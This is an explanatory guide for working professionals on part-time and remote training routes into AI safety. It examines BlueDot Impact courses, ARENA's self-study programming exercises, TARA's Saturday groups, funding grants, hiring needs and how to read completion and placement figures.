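# Part-time and remote training for working professionals entering AI safety

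## Who needs a part-time route, and what are the alternatives?

AI safety is the research, engineering, policy and support work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. People do this work at AI companies, universities, government bodies and nonprofits. They often enter the field through fellowships, which are selective, time-limited research posts with a mentor, usually full-time and paid. Several organisations offer part-time preparation for people who already have jobs. BlueDot Impact runs online courses in which small groups meet to discuss set readings. ARENA publishes programming exercises in machine learning, the family of methods behind current AI systems. People work through these exercises alone or on Saturdays in TARA, a 14-week programme. AI Safety Camp forms remote teams for research projects.

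Some working professionals don't need part-time training. A good software engineer may already be employable in AI safety, and someone with savings may do better to stop working and train full-time.

### What the jobs ask of a newcomer

Technical research has the steepest entry requirements in the field. Most of it is either empirical, meaning experiments on existing AI models, or theoretical, which is closer to mathematics and has fewer posts. *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, distinguishes research leads, who choose the questions and manage a team, from contributors, who carry out the research. The difference matters to people in mid-career because the vast majority of leads have a PhD, which takes four to six years, while contributors can often do without one. Many contributors are research engineers, who build and run machine-learning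 experiments.

Employers have offered rough tests for that job. Google DeepMind's safety team said it would probably interview people who shared its interests and could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. A hiring manager at Anthropic wanted to hear from anyone who could, with a few weeks' work, add a complex new feature to a major machine-learning library or fix a very serious bug in one. Both tests predate AI agents that now write whole features on their own, so passing them with an agent's help is probably weaker evidence of skill than passing them used to be.

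MATS Research, which runs a full-time fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It concluded that senior engineers get far more out of AI agents than juniors do, because they notice when generated code is badly designed. Organisations also expected to need fewer people to carry out junior technical work within two to five years. A beginner who learns programming slowly in the evenings may therefore find fewer junior jobs by the time they are ready to apply.

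Policy work calls for different experience. Much of the work consists of explaining technical matters to non-specialists in meetings and memos. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), based on answers from 38 leaders of AI safety organisations, reports that a newcomer needs one to three years of general policy experience. The people MATS Research interviewed wanted candidates to have direct experience of government, since reading does not teach anyone how to time a proposal or work with people across party lines. MATS Research held fewer interviews on governance than on technical work, so its evidence on governance is more limited.

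Organisations also need people to hire staff, do the accounts, find offices and deal with the press. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, said in a 2026 interview for the group that many organisations name operations among their worst shortages, and that people with no background in AI can move into operations, communications or policy within a couple of months. Several leaders in the 2025 survey thought a BlueDot course or a fellowship could teach enough about AI for any job outside technical research, if the applicant was talented or had one to three years' experience in a relevant skill.

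For *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, BlueDot spoke to more than ten hiring managers, who asked for people who could lead work without supervision from the start. They counted years of experience outside AI safety, as long as candidates had thought seriously about the risks and could explain why the work mattered to them.

### The usual steps, and which ones a person can skip

Todd described a standard sequence in that interview. Newcomers take a crash course in the main problems and proposed solutions, pick a broad kind of work, and talk to as many people in the field as possible about what someone with their skills could do. They then apply for jobs and fellowships, and do a small project on the side to show what they can do. Those who need technical or policy skills also have to train in them, which takes much longer than any other step. If no offers come, Todd suggests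 spending a year or two learning a useful skill in another field, or helping from within an existing job.

Few people need every step. A PhD is unnecessary for most jobs in the field. Experienced software engineers can often skip long study of machine learning. BlueDot's *I'm an experienced SWE* advises them not to spend hundreds of hours on it when they could contribute in other ways. They can speed up experiments that run on a single processor, or repair test runs that fail overnight. Someone with a few years in finance or communications can skip the technical training.

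Fellowships are harder to skip for people who want to do research but have no record in it. MATS Research attributes this to a shortage of supervisors. An organisation that cannot spare anyone to train a junior colleague will hire only people who need little help. The evidence it trusts most is having worked with the applicant, or a strong reference from a known colleague who has. Fellowships supply that evidence, whereas a discussion course gives a future employer much less chance to watch someone do research.

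Leaders in the 80,000 Hours survey strongly urged applicants to make their work and thinking public. In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Marais (2026), a freelance web designer, doubted that writing is a good use of most people's time. Ben West, who hires for such roles, agreed in a comment and said he would tell applicants to demonstrate success at the thing they want to be hired for. Engineers can follow both pieces of advice at once, since a bug fixed in an open-source safety tool is both public and a sample of the job. For someone in operations, the two differ, and West's advice looks more useful.

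### What keeps working people out of full-time programmes

BlueDot's full-time option, the Deep Field Fellowship, takes eight weeks in person in San Francisco, and BlueDot's *Programs* lists it for 1 February to 26 March 2027. BlueDot pays for flights, housing and food, but a participant still needs an employer willing to grant two months' leave, or has to resign, and a parent has to arrange childcare. People from abroad also need permission to enter the United States to attend. *Widening AI safety's talent pipeline*, by the organisers of TARA, also starts from the observation that full-time fellowships overseas are out of reach for many skilled engineers and researchers.

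Location remains a problem after training. Technical jobs cluster in the San Francisco Bay Area and London, according to 80,000 Hours, though remote work is becoming more common. *How to be an AI safety research engineer*, whose author works from Christchurch, New Zealand, still recommends spending time in one of those hubs because people learn more there. It also tells readers to expect about a year of study and job hunting, and to make sure they can afford it.

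Marais tried to make the move without giving up an income. After six months of treating paid work as a side project, Marais had nearly finished two voluntary projects for AI safety organisations and had some promising leads, but no paid contract in the field. In the comments on the post, Karen Maria Alston asked whether the field was selecting people who can withstand long uncertainty over those who could contribute most, and mentioned a mentor who was leaving because of family obligations and the need to earn. Another commenter said that if organisations were really desperate for generalists, nobody would have to work unpaid for months to become one. These are a few personal accounts from people who had not yet succeeded, but they seem at odds with Todd's figure of a couple of months.

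There are also few jobs available. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 open roles at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Early-career applicants could realistically apply for 6% of them, or about four jobs, while 46% had an explicitly senior title. The count excludes the largest AI companies and unadvertised posts. An engineer with ten years' experience can apply for senior engineering jobs, but a lawyer who retrains as an engineer is competing for the few early-career ones.

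### Apply now, leave work, or study alongside a job

80,000 Hours tells strong software engineers that they could apply now for contributor roles in empirical research, even without a background in machine learning, though such a background helps. It argues that people learn more on the job than they could by preparing for it, and that nobody needs to know everything before applying. BlueDot also tells experienced engineers to "Start applying", and adds that many organisations want engineers even when they have not advertised a post. Applying takes some evenings, and applicants who are rejected still have their current jobs.

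However, BlueDot addressed that advice to graduates of its technical course, who had already done some part-time study. The advice also doesn't apply to every job. MATS Research found that the leading AI companies fill many of the jobs building safety measures into products with their own engineers, who know the company's systems. And an applicant whose programming is average, or who cannot yet discuss AI risk sensibly, will mostly get rejections.

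Funders of career changes make the case for leaving work. BlueDot will not pay for a career transition that someone pursues alongside a job, even a part-time one. The terms in BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants*, as of November 2026, are these:

- A grant runs from $20,000 to $200,000. BlueDot has awarded $5.3 million across 84 grants, which makes an average of about $63,000.
- The application takes around 45 minutes and a decision about two weeks. Applicants need not have taken a BlueDot course.
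- Recipients work full-time on the transition, send weekly updates and return any money left over if they find a full-time job.
- BlueDot does not generally fund master's degrees or PhDs, and it cannot send money to 23 countries and territories, among them India, China and Russia.

Full-time study is faster. Three hundred hours, a fair reading of DeepMind's "few hundred", takes less than eight weeks at 40 hours a week and about nine months at eight hours a week. Todd sees a reason to hurry, because AI may soon automate much of AI research itself, and the years before that happens could matter most. But Todd also thinks most people should not plan as though only the next three years count, and that younger people in particular may do more good by building skills for somewhat later.

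People who quit their jobs to enter AI safety may give up their salary and still fail to move into the field. A grant shifts part of that risk to the funder, but only for people who can win one. BlueDot looks for evidence that applicants are "already moving": recent research, writing, technical or policy work, or strong achievements in a comparable field. People who are still employed have to produce most of that evidence in the evenings.

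Two other funding sources are less strict. BlueDot's *Grants* page lists Rapid Grants of up to $20,000 for projects and testing ideas. BlueDot has made 1,359 of these grants, averaging a little over $3,000. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, offers *Career development and transition funding*, which is open to applicants in any country and can pay for degrees and independent study. One recipient, Robi Rahman, used a grant for four months of part-time study and internships while completing a master's degree, and later worked at the research group Epoch AI. Coefficient Giving chose which recipients to describe, so we can't tell from his example how common such outcomes are.

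People who run part-time programmes, including TARA's organisers and Apart Research, favour studying part-time first. Apart runs weekend research contests so that people can test their fit without relocating or taking a career break. Those who do well in these 48-hour contests can go on to a project of four to six weeks and then to a fellowship of four to six months. Someone who discovers in week three that they dislike debugging experiments will have lost only a few evenings if they kept their job while studying. Part-time work also produces the sample projects that employers and grantmakers ask for.

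Independent study alongside a job has drawbacks. 80,000 Hours warns that many people find independent study hard because it comes with little structure or mentorship. A weekly group provides some structure but less mentorship. Lack of progress is also hard to interpret, because someone who studies after a full day's work and an hour of putting children to bed may be struggling because they are tired or because they are unsuited to research.

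### How to read an outcome figure

The case for any of these routes depends partly on how many people get jobs afterwards, which organisers can honestly report in several ways. For example, a hypothetical course admits 100 people, and 60 finish. A year later, 30 of the finishers answer a survey. Twelve of those 30 have AI safety jobs, but 5 of the 12 had their offers before the course began.

The completion rate is the share of those who started, or of those whom the organisers admitted, who met the requirements for finishing. Here it is 60% of those admitted. The placement rate is the share of a stated group who hold an AI safety job or fellowship by a stated date, and it changes with the group:

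| Placement rate | Calculation | Group |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 12 of 30 | Finishers who answered the survey |
| 20% | 12 of 60 | All finishers |
| 12% | 12 of 100 | Everyone admitted |
| 7% | 7 of 100 | Everyone admitted, counting only jobs offered after the course began |

The 40% is probably too high for all finishers, because people with good news are more likely to answer. The 20% is probably too low, because it is correct only if none of the 30 finishers who didn't answer has a job. If all 30 had one, the true figure would be 42 of 60, or 70%, so the low response rate leaves a possible range of 20% to 70%.

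Some advice quotes such figures loosely. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* says that people who take a BlueDot course have "around a 30% chance" of getting a job. The guide does not state which intake that covers, whether it includes people who dropped out, or how many participants already worked in the field, so readers cannot tell which row of the table the figure belongs in.

Even the 7% does not measure the course's counterfactual effect, which is the difference it made compared with what participants would have done without it. The seven people who found jobs were motivated enough to apply and good enough to get in, and some would have found work anyway. To estimate how many, the organisers could follow 100 similar applicants whom they turned away. If 5 of those found AI safety jobs over the same period, the course would have added about 2 jobs per 100 people. This estimate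 depends on how similar the two groups are, so admitting borderline applicants by lottery would make it much stronger.

Support may also bring forward a career change that would have happened anyway. Bryce Cai, another recipient of Coefficient Giving's funding, estimated that without the grant the move into AI safety would have come several months later. This is only one person's guess, but if it is right, the grant added months of work in the field rather than a whole career. A placement can also be worth more to the person than to the field. If the employer would otherwise have hired an equally good candidate, the graduate gains a job but the number of people working on AI safety stays the same.

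## What does a BlueDot course involve, and where do its graduates go?

BlueDot's courses began with a discussion group in Cambridge, England, that met to discuss a paper or blog post. Regulars had large gaps in their knowledge, and keen newcomers often left because nobody had taught them the basics. In late 2020, the AI researcher Richard Ngo offered to write a structured reading list. He and another researcher, Evan Hubinger, tested it with ten leaders of local groups in early 2021, and that summer 168 people took part in an online round. They read for about two hours a week and met for an hour and a half in groups of about five, each led by a facilitator.

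Jamie Bernardi, who ran these courses from 2021 under the name AI Safety Fundamentals, had planned to keep doing research alongside them. Demand grew too fast for that, and Bernardi and colleagues founded BlueDot Impact in August 2022. In its early years, it ran every course at about five hours a week for two to three months, because it expected that the people it most wanted would already have demanding jobs. Its courses are now shorter and start more often. According to BlueDot Impact's *About us*, the first course had 400 participants, monthly courses began in 2025, and total participants passed 10,000 in 2026.

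Most people start with AGI Strategy, a general introduction to where AI is heading and what could go wrong, and can then specialise in technical safety, governance or biosecurity. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

### A week in the part-time technical course

People who take BlueDot Impact's technical course alongside a job spend about five hours a week on it for six weeks. The schedule in *Technical AI Safety* includes two to three hours of reading and writing each week, and a two-hour Zoom call with about eight peers and a facilitator who knows the field.

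As of May 2026, the third unit of BlueDot Impact's course is about detecting danger. Participants prepare for 2 hours 40 minutes before the call. They first spend 1 hour 40 minutes on evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do and tends to do, then an hour on how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta (their choice) tests its models. The second unit's reading, on training safer models, takes 3 hours 25 minutes, which is more than the advertised maximum. Jones (2024), in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, reported that BlueDot's time estimates for technical reading were often too low, so a participant with little background should probably keep a spare hour each week.

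In the 2024 course that Jones reviewed, facilitators filled much of each call with structured exercises. Participants might think about a question alone, compare answers with a partner and then report to the group. Participants told BlueDot that the calls helped them understand the material and meet people, and that knowing they would be meeting their group made them do the reading.

Applicants to the technical course need to know roughly how companies train language models, which BlueDot teaches in a free two-hour course. The weekly work is reading, writing and discussion, and requires no programming. Participants build something in a separate course, the Technical AI Safety Project Sprint.

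| Course | Total hours | How the hours fall |
|---|---|---|
| AGI Strategy | 25 | 5 hours a week for 5 weeks, or 5 hours a day for 5 days |
| Technical AI Safety | 30 | 5 hours a week for 6 weeks, or 5 hours a day for 6 days |
| Frontier AI Governance | 25 in July 2026, probably more since | Weekly units with a live discussion |
| Technical AI Safety Project Sprint | 25 (30 in July 2026) | Independent work, with a one-hour group check-in each week |

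The governance course seems to have become longer. BlueDot Impact listed it at 25 hours in July 2026, but by November gave a range of 25 to 40 hours for its courses. AI Safety Montréal's *Frontier AI Governance course* describes a local group that follows the same curriculum. That autumn, the group set four to five hours of reading and exercises for each of six units, which would come to roughly 40 hours with a two-hour call each week.

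The intensive versions cover the same content as the part-time ones, so an employee can take AGI Strategy in one week of annual leave. For the part-time version, BlueDot asks people when they are free and tries to find a group that fits their schedule. Some cities also have evening groups. AI Safety Montréal's *AGI Strategy course* met on five Mondays from 6 to 9 pm in November and December 2026, with places for 10 to 12 people.

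All of these courses are free. BlueDot considered charging participants in 2024, partly to find out whether they valued the course enough to pay. It decided against the idea and still relied mainly on grants, according to its *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*.

In April 2026 BlueDot Impact was rejecting more than half of applicants to its AGI Strategy course and about 75% of applicants to its governance course. It looks for people who are already doing something, such as writing, building or applying for jobs, and marks down vague plans like "apply for fellowships". It also asks applicants to consider whether they will act fully on the course within six months. Someone who is curious about AI safety but doesn't intend to change jobs may do better with the course materials, which are free online.

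According to BlueDot Impact's course page, *AGI Strategy*, people who complete the course receive a digital certificate. The page doesn't specify how many sessions a participant may miss, so anyone who travels for work may want to ask before starting. BlueDot records attendance at each call and has broken up groups that became too small. In 2024 this forced some people to change their regular meeting time, which is a nuisance for anyone who has arranged childcare around it.

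### How many people finish

BlueDot's latest public completion figures date from 2024, when its alignment course had a series of weekly sessions followed by a project of about 20 hours. (Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend.) Jones compared the June 2024 intake with earlier ones:

| Intake | Attended session 8 | Submitted a project | Submitted a high-quality project |
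|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Not tracked | 17% | Not given |
| March 2024 | 71% | 36% | 15% |
| June 2024 | 67% | 50% | 28% |

In March, about half of those who stayed to the end of the discussions never submitted a project. BlueDot responded by keeping people in the same group for the project phase, giving them templates for the proposal and write-up, showing them good examples and having them set weekly goals. It made these changes at once, so the rise from 36% to 50% doesn't show which of them worked. Jones thought attendance had slipped because the June course was a week longer.

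These percentages are a poor guide to the current courses, and BlueDot does not appear to have published a completion rate for those. AGI Strategy lasts five weeks and has no long project at the end, so a larger share of participants probably finish it than finished the 2024 course. People who take the intensive version have less time to drop out.

### The 2022 intake, two years later

BlueDot has traced one intake in detail, from its 2022 alignment course. It received 450 applications and made 342 offers, and the course cost £440 per student. Staff judged from application forms and CVs that 18 of the 342 already worked on AI safety. They later searched LinkedIn, personal websites and blog posts for signs of each person's work, sent out a survey in January 2024, and counted 123 people working on AI safety more or less full-time. BlueDot reports this as 37%, though 123 of 342 is 36%.

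This placement rate is fairly strict because the 342 include people who dropped out. Looking everyone up also reduces the risk of hearing only from people with good news. But BlueDot's own staff decided what counted as AI safety work, and they had an obvious interest in a high rate.

The number working in the field rose by 105. Of these, 85 had written in their applications that they wanted to work on AI safety and had at least tentative plans. BlueDot credits the course with helping them find good jobs sooner and do them better. The other 20 had either planned a different career or made no plans. BlueDot compared their applications with what they did next and their survey answers, and judged that most of them would not have entered the field without the course, but it counted all 20 in its conclusion.

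At £440 each, 342 students cost about £150,000, or roughly £7,500 for each of the 20. If "most" means 15 people, that rises to about £10,000. Both figures are small next to a typical career transition grant, but they leave out the cost of any fellowships or degrees those people needed afterwards, and the value of the help the other 85 received.

The larger problem is that BlueDot had no comparison group. AI safety grew quickly between 2022 and 2024, and many people who had never considered such work began to take the risks seriously after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Some of the 20 might have been among them. If the share of similar people working in AI safety had risen from 5% to 25% over the same two years without the course, the course would account for 11 of the 31 percentage points by which its participants' share rose. Nobody knows the real figure, though BlueDot could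 have got a rough idea by looking up the 108 applicants to whom it made no offer.

BlueDot expects its current courses to do more good than the 2022 one, because it has improved the teaching and there are more jobs in the field. The 2022 course was a fixed list of readings with a few open-ended questions, and BlueDot struggled to recruit enough facilitators. But 36% isn't a reliable estimate of a 2026 applicant's chance of a job, because BlueDot has trained many more people since 2022 and each graduate has more competitors for the few early-career vacancies.

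### The claim that a quarter of graduates land "impactful roles"

In November 2026, BlueDot Impact stated on its homepage that "25% of our graduates land impactful roles within six months of completing a course." It doesn't define an impactful role there. The term could mean only full-time jobs in AI safety, or it could include fellowships, biosecurity work and government posts with some connection to AI. It might also include living on a BlueDot grant, in which case the rate would partly measure BlueDot's own spending. "Graduates" presumably excludes people who dropped out, but BlueDot doesn't say so, and it gives no intake, sample size or method.

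Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Fundamentals* includes a copy of the homepage from 20 March 2026, which has the same sentence and a count of more than 6,000 alumni. By November the count was above 10,000, but the sentence had not changed. The rate may have held steady while thousands more people took the courses, or BlueDot may not have recalculated it.

BlueDot's other figures limit what the claim can mean. A quarter of 10,000 is 2,500 people, about the size of the whole field. In an October 2026 interview published by BlueDot Impact, its chief executive, Dewi Erwan, put the number of people working full-time on making AI go well at two to three thousand. But on its course pages, BlueDot claims only that hundreds of the people it has trained now do this work.

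The two claims can both be true if the 25% refers to a smaller group. Many alumni joined too recently for six months to have passed. If half of the 6,000 alumni from March had finished a course, a quarter of the finishers would be 750 people, which fits "hundreds" but is only about 12% of everyone who started. This is guesswork, but it shows how much lower the rate could be for someone deciding whether to enrol, who doesn't yet know whether they will finish.

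BlueDot's selection of applicants further complicates the claim. It favours people who are already looking for a way into the field and expect to act within six months, so some of the graduates it reports as having found a role within six months would have found one anyway.

### What the courses leave out

BlueDot is fairly frank about the limits of its teaching. Jones judged that participants in 2024 learned the main safety techniques very well, and most could recall the gist of them in interviews. He thought the course did an "okay, but not excellent" job of teaching skills. Participants' research taste, the ability to tell good research ideas from bad ones, mostly went from poor to okay. Some wanted more programming exercises, and many who got stuck while building their projects wanted help with research engineering.

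In 2026 BlueDot told AGI Strategy graduates who wanted to take its governance course that it views AGI Strategy as "a prerequisite and not as a ticket" to that course. It added that those whose main next step was another course might "need more time". In a profile for job seekers, BlueDot wrote that "training alone isn't enough", and it now also gives grants and introduces promising people to employers. In *About this blog*, BlueDot advises newcomers to start from a problem they want to solve rather than from open jobs.

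BlueDot has also experimented with teaching in person. BlueDot Impact's *Context Week* describes four days in Berkeley, from 31 August to 3 September 2026, with 24 participants, some of whom already worked in the field. They read primary sources, argued positions assigned by the organisers and compared strategies for dealing with advanced AI. Each also drafted a memo on their career options and got feedback on their plans. The experiment is over, and BlueDot has not reported what the participants did next. It also did not compare them with people who had studied the same material online, so it is hard to tell whether the residential format was worth the travel.

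BlueDot's main offering for building practical skill is the sprint, in which participants spend 25 hours extending a paper, repairing a research tool or repeating an experiment, and then publish a write-up. Unlike a certificate, the write-up gives employers results they can inspect. In the five-week January 2026 round, Ivan Wiryadi tested whether a published method for detecting high-stakes conversations from a language model's internal activity worked in Indonesian, a language it had not been trained on. On one model, the average score fell only from 0.905 to 0.896, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

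BlueDot Impact expects applicants to its *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint* to be comfortable with coding already, because the mentors help people choose and refine a project and do not teach programming. AGI Strategy, the technical course and the sprint together take about 80 hours, and participants spend only the last 25 building anything. Google DeepMind's informal test for research engineers assumed a few hundred hours spent reproducing a single paper. An experienced engineer may already have most of the skill that test measures, but other people have to practise elsewhere. Jones noted that BlueDot had begun pointing participants towards ARENA's exercises, which TARA's Saturday groups work through together.

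## Can the ARENA materials be learned alongside a job?

ARENA (Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) is a full-time programming course of four or five weeks at the London Initiative for Safe AI, an office that several AI safety organisations share. Few people with jobs can attend, but ARENA publishes the same exercises free online and doesn't expect people who study them at home to keep up with the London pace. Those people have no teachers or partner to work with, and they have to find time to study.

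### What the exercises cover

The material had five chapters by August 2026, according to Classmethod's *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* (2026):

- Fundamentals covers PyTorch, a widely used software library for building neural networks, and the methods by which such networks learn.
- Transformers and interpretability begins with building a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models. Learners then look inside trained models to find out which parts produce a given behaviour.
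- Reinforcement learning means training by trial, error and reward. Learners start with simple games and work up to training a language model.
- Evaluations covers writing tests for AI models, and building AI agents to test.
- Alignment science, the newest chapter, is closer to current safety research.

In a 2025 guide, *How to work through the ARENA program on your own*, a graduate complained that the material had almost nothing on how to align AI systems. The new chapter partly fills that gap, and people who want the main ideas first can learn them from BlueDot's technical course.

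For its autumn 2026 intake, ARENA (2026) wanted people who could code well in Python and knew some linear algebra, calculus and probability. It also planned to send participants about eight hours of preparatory work. Someone who has never programmed has to learn Python first, and the time estimates below don't include that.

### Building a small language model

In one day of the London course, participants build GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, from scratch. They write the code in small pieces, and ready-made tests check their work. The model works like this:

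1. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The learner's code turns each token into a list of numbers and adds information about its position.
2. The next piece is attention, which lets the model use earlier words to interpret the current one. For each token, the code scores that token and every earlier one for relevance. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, then uses them to take a weighted average of information from those tokens. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of about 67%, 24% and 9%.
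3. A small neural network then processes each token separately. Attention and this network together make one block, and the smallest version of GPT-2 has 12 blocks in a row.
4. The last piece produces a probability for every possible next token. The code picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

The 2025 guide singles out the attention mechanism as code learners should write themselves. It suggests that learners who get stuck take only the missing piece from the published solution, then continue on their own. For routine tasks such as logging results, it says it is fine to read the solution and remember it.

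Other self-study curricula give less step-by-step help than ARENA. Jacob Hilton's *Deep Learning Curriculum* relies more on research papers and larger, more open exercises. It suits people who already know some machine learning, and some people use it alongside ARENA. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, recommends studying the relevant material and then starting very short research projects, according to *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*.

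### How many hours it takes alone

ARENA asked the participants in its eighth intake (ARENA 8.0, from 25 May to 26 June 2026) how long they would have needed to reach the same level alone. Their average answer was 9.6 weeks for four weeks of material. If they meant 40-hour weeks, the estimates work out as follows:

| Chapter | Weeks in London | Estimated weeks alone | Hours alone | Weeks at 10 hours a week |
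|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamentals | 1 | 2.6 | 104 | 10 |
| Interpretability | 1 | 2.4 | 96 | 10 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 3.3 | 132 | 13 |
| Evaluations | 1 | 1.3 | 52 | 5 |
| Total | 4 | 9.6 | 384 | 38 |

The 40-hour week is an assumption. A day at ARENA includes about six hours of actual work, so participants may have been thinking of 30-hour weeks. That would reduce the total to 288 hours, or 29 weeks at ten hours a week.

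The estimates are also weak because participants were guessing about something they hadn't done, at the end of a course they had enjoyed. Some had finished only about half the interpretability material in London. The group's estimate for that chapter was 2.4 weeks, down from 3.2 in the previous intake, even though ARENA had added material to it.

*ARENA learning experience*, an independent learner's log, records 42.7 hours on an older version of the course, including 10 hours on a chapter about large-scale training that is no longer in the main curriculum. The other 32.7 hours, spent on fundamentals, interpretability and reinforcement learning, are about a tenth of the 332 hours in the table. The learner skipped many exercises and already knew some of the material. Still, judging from this log, the time seems to depend more on how much people choose to do than on how fast they work.

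The 2025 guide advises independent learners to use the material selectively, doing nearly all of the transformer day and the day on image-recognition networks, and skipping the sections on ray tracing and on training across several processors. A commenter pointed out that at one day's material a week, the whole course would take about half a year, which is a long time to put off starting a project.

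ARBOx, a two-week Oxford version of the course, gives an idea of what a shorter selection could look like. Its second intake spent seven days on exercises and three on a project. At six hours a day, and again assuming that working alone takes 2.4 times as long as the London course, the exercises would take about 100 hours alone, or ten weeks at ten hours a week. This estimate is rough because it relies on the same guesses as the table.

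The guide also suggests that anyone unsure about studying alone test it by doing enough of the prerequisites to get by, then the image-recognition day and the transformer day, and noting how long each takes. Finishing an exercise doesn't always mean understanding it, though. *Deco's Quick takes* describes changing careers and getting more out of flashcards, videos and extra reading than out of completing exercises. Deco made a separate copy of the syllabus to work through more slowly.

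### What people get from the London course

ARENA 8.0 received 571 applications. ARENA reports 30 offers in one passage and 35 people selected in another, so it accepted about 5% or 6%. Of the 27 who started, 26 finished. Twelve of the 26 had or were pursuing doctorates, eight came from AI safety work or fellowships, and only four had worked as professional software engineers for more than a year. Their results are therefore a poor guide for a typical mid-career engineer.

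Participants rated their own skills out of 10 before and after the course. The average rose from 3.7 to 6.4 in interpretability, from 3.0 to 6.0 in reinforcement learning and from 3.7 to 7.3 in evaluations. Confidence in building a simple transformer rose from 6.6 to 9.2. People who have just worked hard at something tend to feel they have improved, so testing whether they could write the code without help would give better evidence.

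The job figures are a poor measure of the course's effect. On the last day, six of the 26 participants (23%) had confirmed full-time jobs in AI safety, but all six had their offers before the course began. Another six were in hiring processes, and two of them said this was a direct result of attending. In the fifth intake, ARENA counted eight people with confirmed offers, most of whom already had them when they arrived. Many of these people came to prepare for a job they already had. A survey on the last day also misses anyone who finds work later, so the true effect could be larger.

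Several participants valued the setting more than the exercises. One said that ARENA's main benefit was the structure and motivation to do the learning at all, rather than faster learning. Participants work in pairs and take turns writing code, which makes six or seven hours of concentration a day bearable. When neither partner knows what to do, they ask a teaching assistant. Someone studying alone after work has nobody to keep them accountable and has to rely on published solutions or an AI tool when they get stuck.

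### TARA's Saturday groups

The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) tries to provide that structure for people who can't take five weeks off. Its pilot ran in Sydney and Melbourne from March to May 2025. Participants met on 14 Saturdays, from 9:30 am to 5 pm. Outside the project phase, they also studied for an average of 3 hours 25 minutes during the week, for a total of about 11 hours a week. Each Saturday began with a one-hour lecture. Participants then worked in pairs that changed every week, with help from an online teaching assistant.

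*Widening AI safety's talent pipeline* reports that the group spent three weeks on fundamentals, five on transformers and interpretability, three on evaluations and three on a project. The organisers left out reinforcement learning because the full ARENA curriculum would have taken 25 weeks. At 11 hours a week, that is about 275 hours, close to the lower estimate for studying alone.

TARA chose 21 people from 46 applicants, without interviews. Each paid a bond of A$150 and got A$165 back if they attended at least ten sessions and presented a project. Nineteen of the 21 did so, a completion rate of 90%. The bond, the fixed Saturdays and working with a partner may all have helped, but the pilot's results can't show how much each contributed.

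The 19 people who finished TARA put their chance of completing the ARENA curriculum alone at 41.8% on average, and nine of them put it at 30% or lower. These figures suggest that a weekly group helps a lot, but the gap between 41.8% and TARA's 90% completion rate is not a reliable measure of how much. The question was about the whole curriculum, while TARA taught a little over half of it, at about one ARENA day a week for 11 weeks. The respondents had also just finished a programme they liked, which may have affected their estimates.

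Some participants felt held back by working with a partner of a very different level, and one student became less interested in AI safety work, mainly because the material was hard. Someone who keeps their job while studying gives up fairly little to find out that the work may not suit them.

Only 45% of the pilot's participants were full-time professionals, so its evidence on combining the course with a job comes from nine or ten people. TARA has not reported their results separately from the students'.

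### Where TARA's graduates went, and what it cost

TARA (2026) reports that 60% of the 2025 graduates it surveyed (9 of 15) had secured a fellowship or an AI safety role within a year. The count leaves out six of the 21 people who started. The share of all starters would be 43% if none of those six had secured a position and 71% if all of them had.

In the original grant application, TARA's founder, Yanni Kyriacos, had set a harder target, aiming for a completion rate of at least 80% and for more than 50% of participants to move into AI safety roles within 12 months. The pilot beat the first target. The 60% includes fellowships, which the second target doesn't mention. Even if all nine people had jobs, at least two of the six missing people would also have needed jobs for TARA to pass 50% of those who started. That looks unlikely, because TARA found at six months that 29% had moved into AI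 safety roles and 29% had won further fellowships. It didn't specify whether the two groups overlapped.

There is some direct evidence that the programme helped. At the end of the pilot, the organisers reported that three participants had found part-time AI safety roles because of experience from their projects. One pilot graduate, Zac Broeren, went on to manage TARA's technical programme, though TARA doesn't say whether his job is one of the three.

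TARA's pilot cost A$18,880, or A$899 per participant. Its organisers said they had volunteered or been paid from other grants, and had found free venues. They still thought the format would be 5 to 15 times cheaper than an in-person fellowship. In August 2026 TARA advertised for teachers at A$80 an hour for about 13 hours a week, or A$14,560 over 14 weeks. If each teacher has about 26 participants, as TARA planned for its first round that year, teaching alone costs A$560 per person. Participants pay nothing, and TARA planned to give them computing credits and lunch on Saturdays.

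TARA has grown quickly since the pilot. Kyriacos (2026), in *Yanni Kyriacos's Quick takes*, reported that about 75 people were accepted across six Asia-Pacific cities for the March to June round. That round's topics included reinforcement learning. For the second round of 2026, TARA considered 12 cities, from Auckland to Delhi, and participants have to live near a city that hosts the program.

TARA doesn't appear to have published a completion or placement rate for 2026. According to its recruitment post from that summer, 91% of participants were more likely to pursue a career in AI safety, but the post doesn't specify which rounds this covers. Such figures need some care, because in the pilot's report 15 of 19 finishers (79%) were more motivated to pursue such a career, while a later recruitment post put the pilot's figure at 89%.

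### Exercises or research projects?

Some people doubt that ARENA teaches the right things. *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, by a former participant and teaching assistant who is now a research manager at MATS, proposes replacing most of the course with four one-week research projects. Applicants would learn the main points of the existing exercises beforehand, and an optional first week would cover practical matters such as setting up computing infrastructure and coding with AI.

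The argument is that ARENA's exercises are small and have a correct answer, whereas researchers have to decide which experiment to run and work out whether a strange result is a discovery or a bug. ARENA's method of writing exercises lends this some support. As *How ARENA course material gets made* explains, the writer first replicates a piece of research and then turns it into exercises, so the writer has already made many of the hard decisions before a learner starts. Another former participant commented that solving the exercises had not done much for their research, and that they had gained more from the confidence, the friendships and the people in the London office.

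The proposal also suggests that ARENA mostly identifies people who were already good. At least four people went from ARBOx to leading fellowships after only two weeks of training, and the proposal suggests they had a very good chance of getting in anyway.

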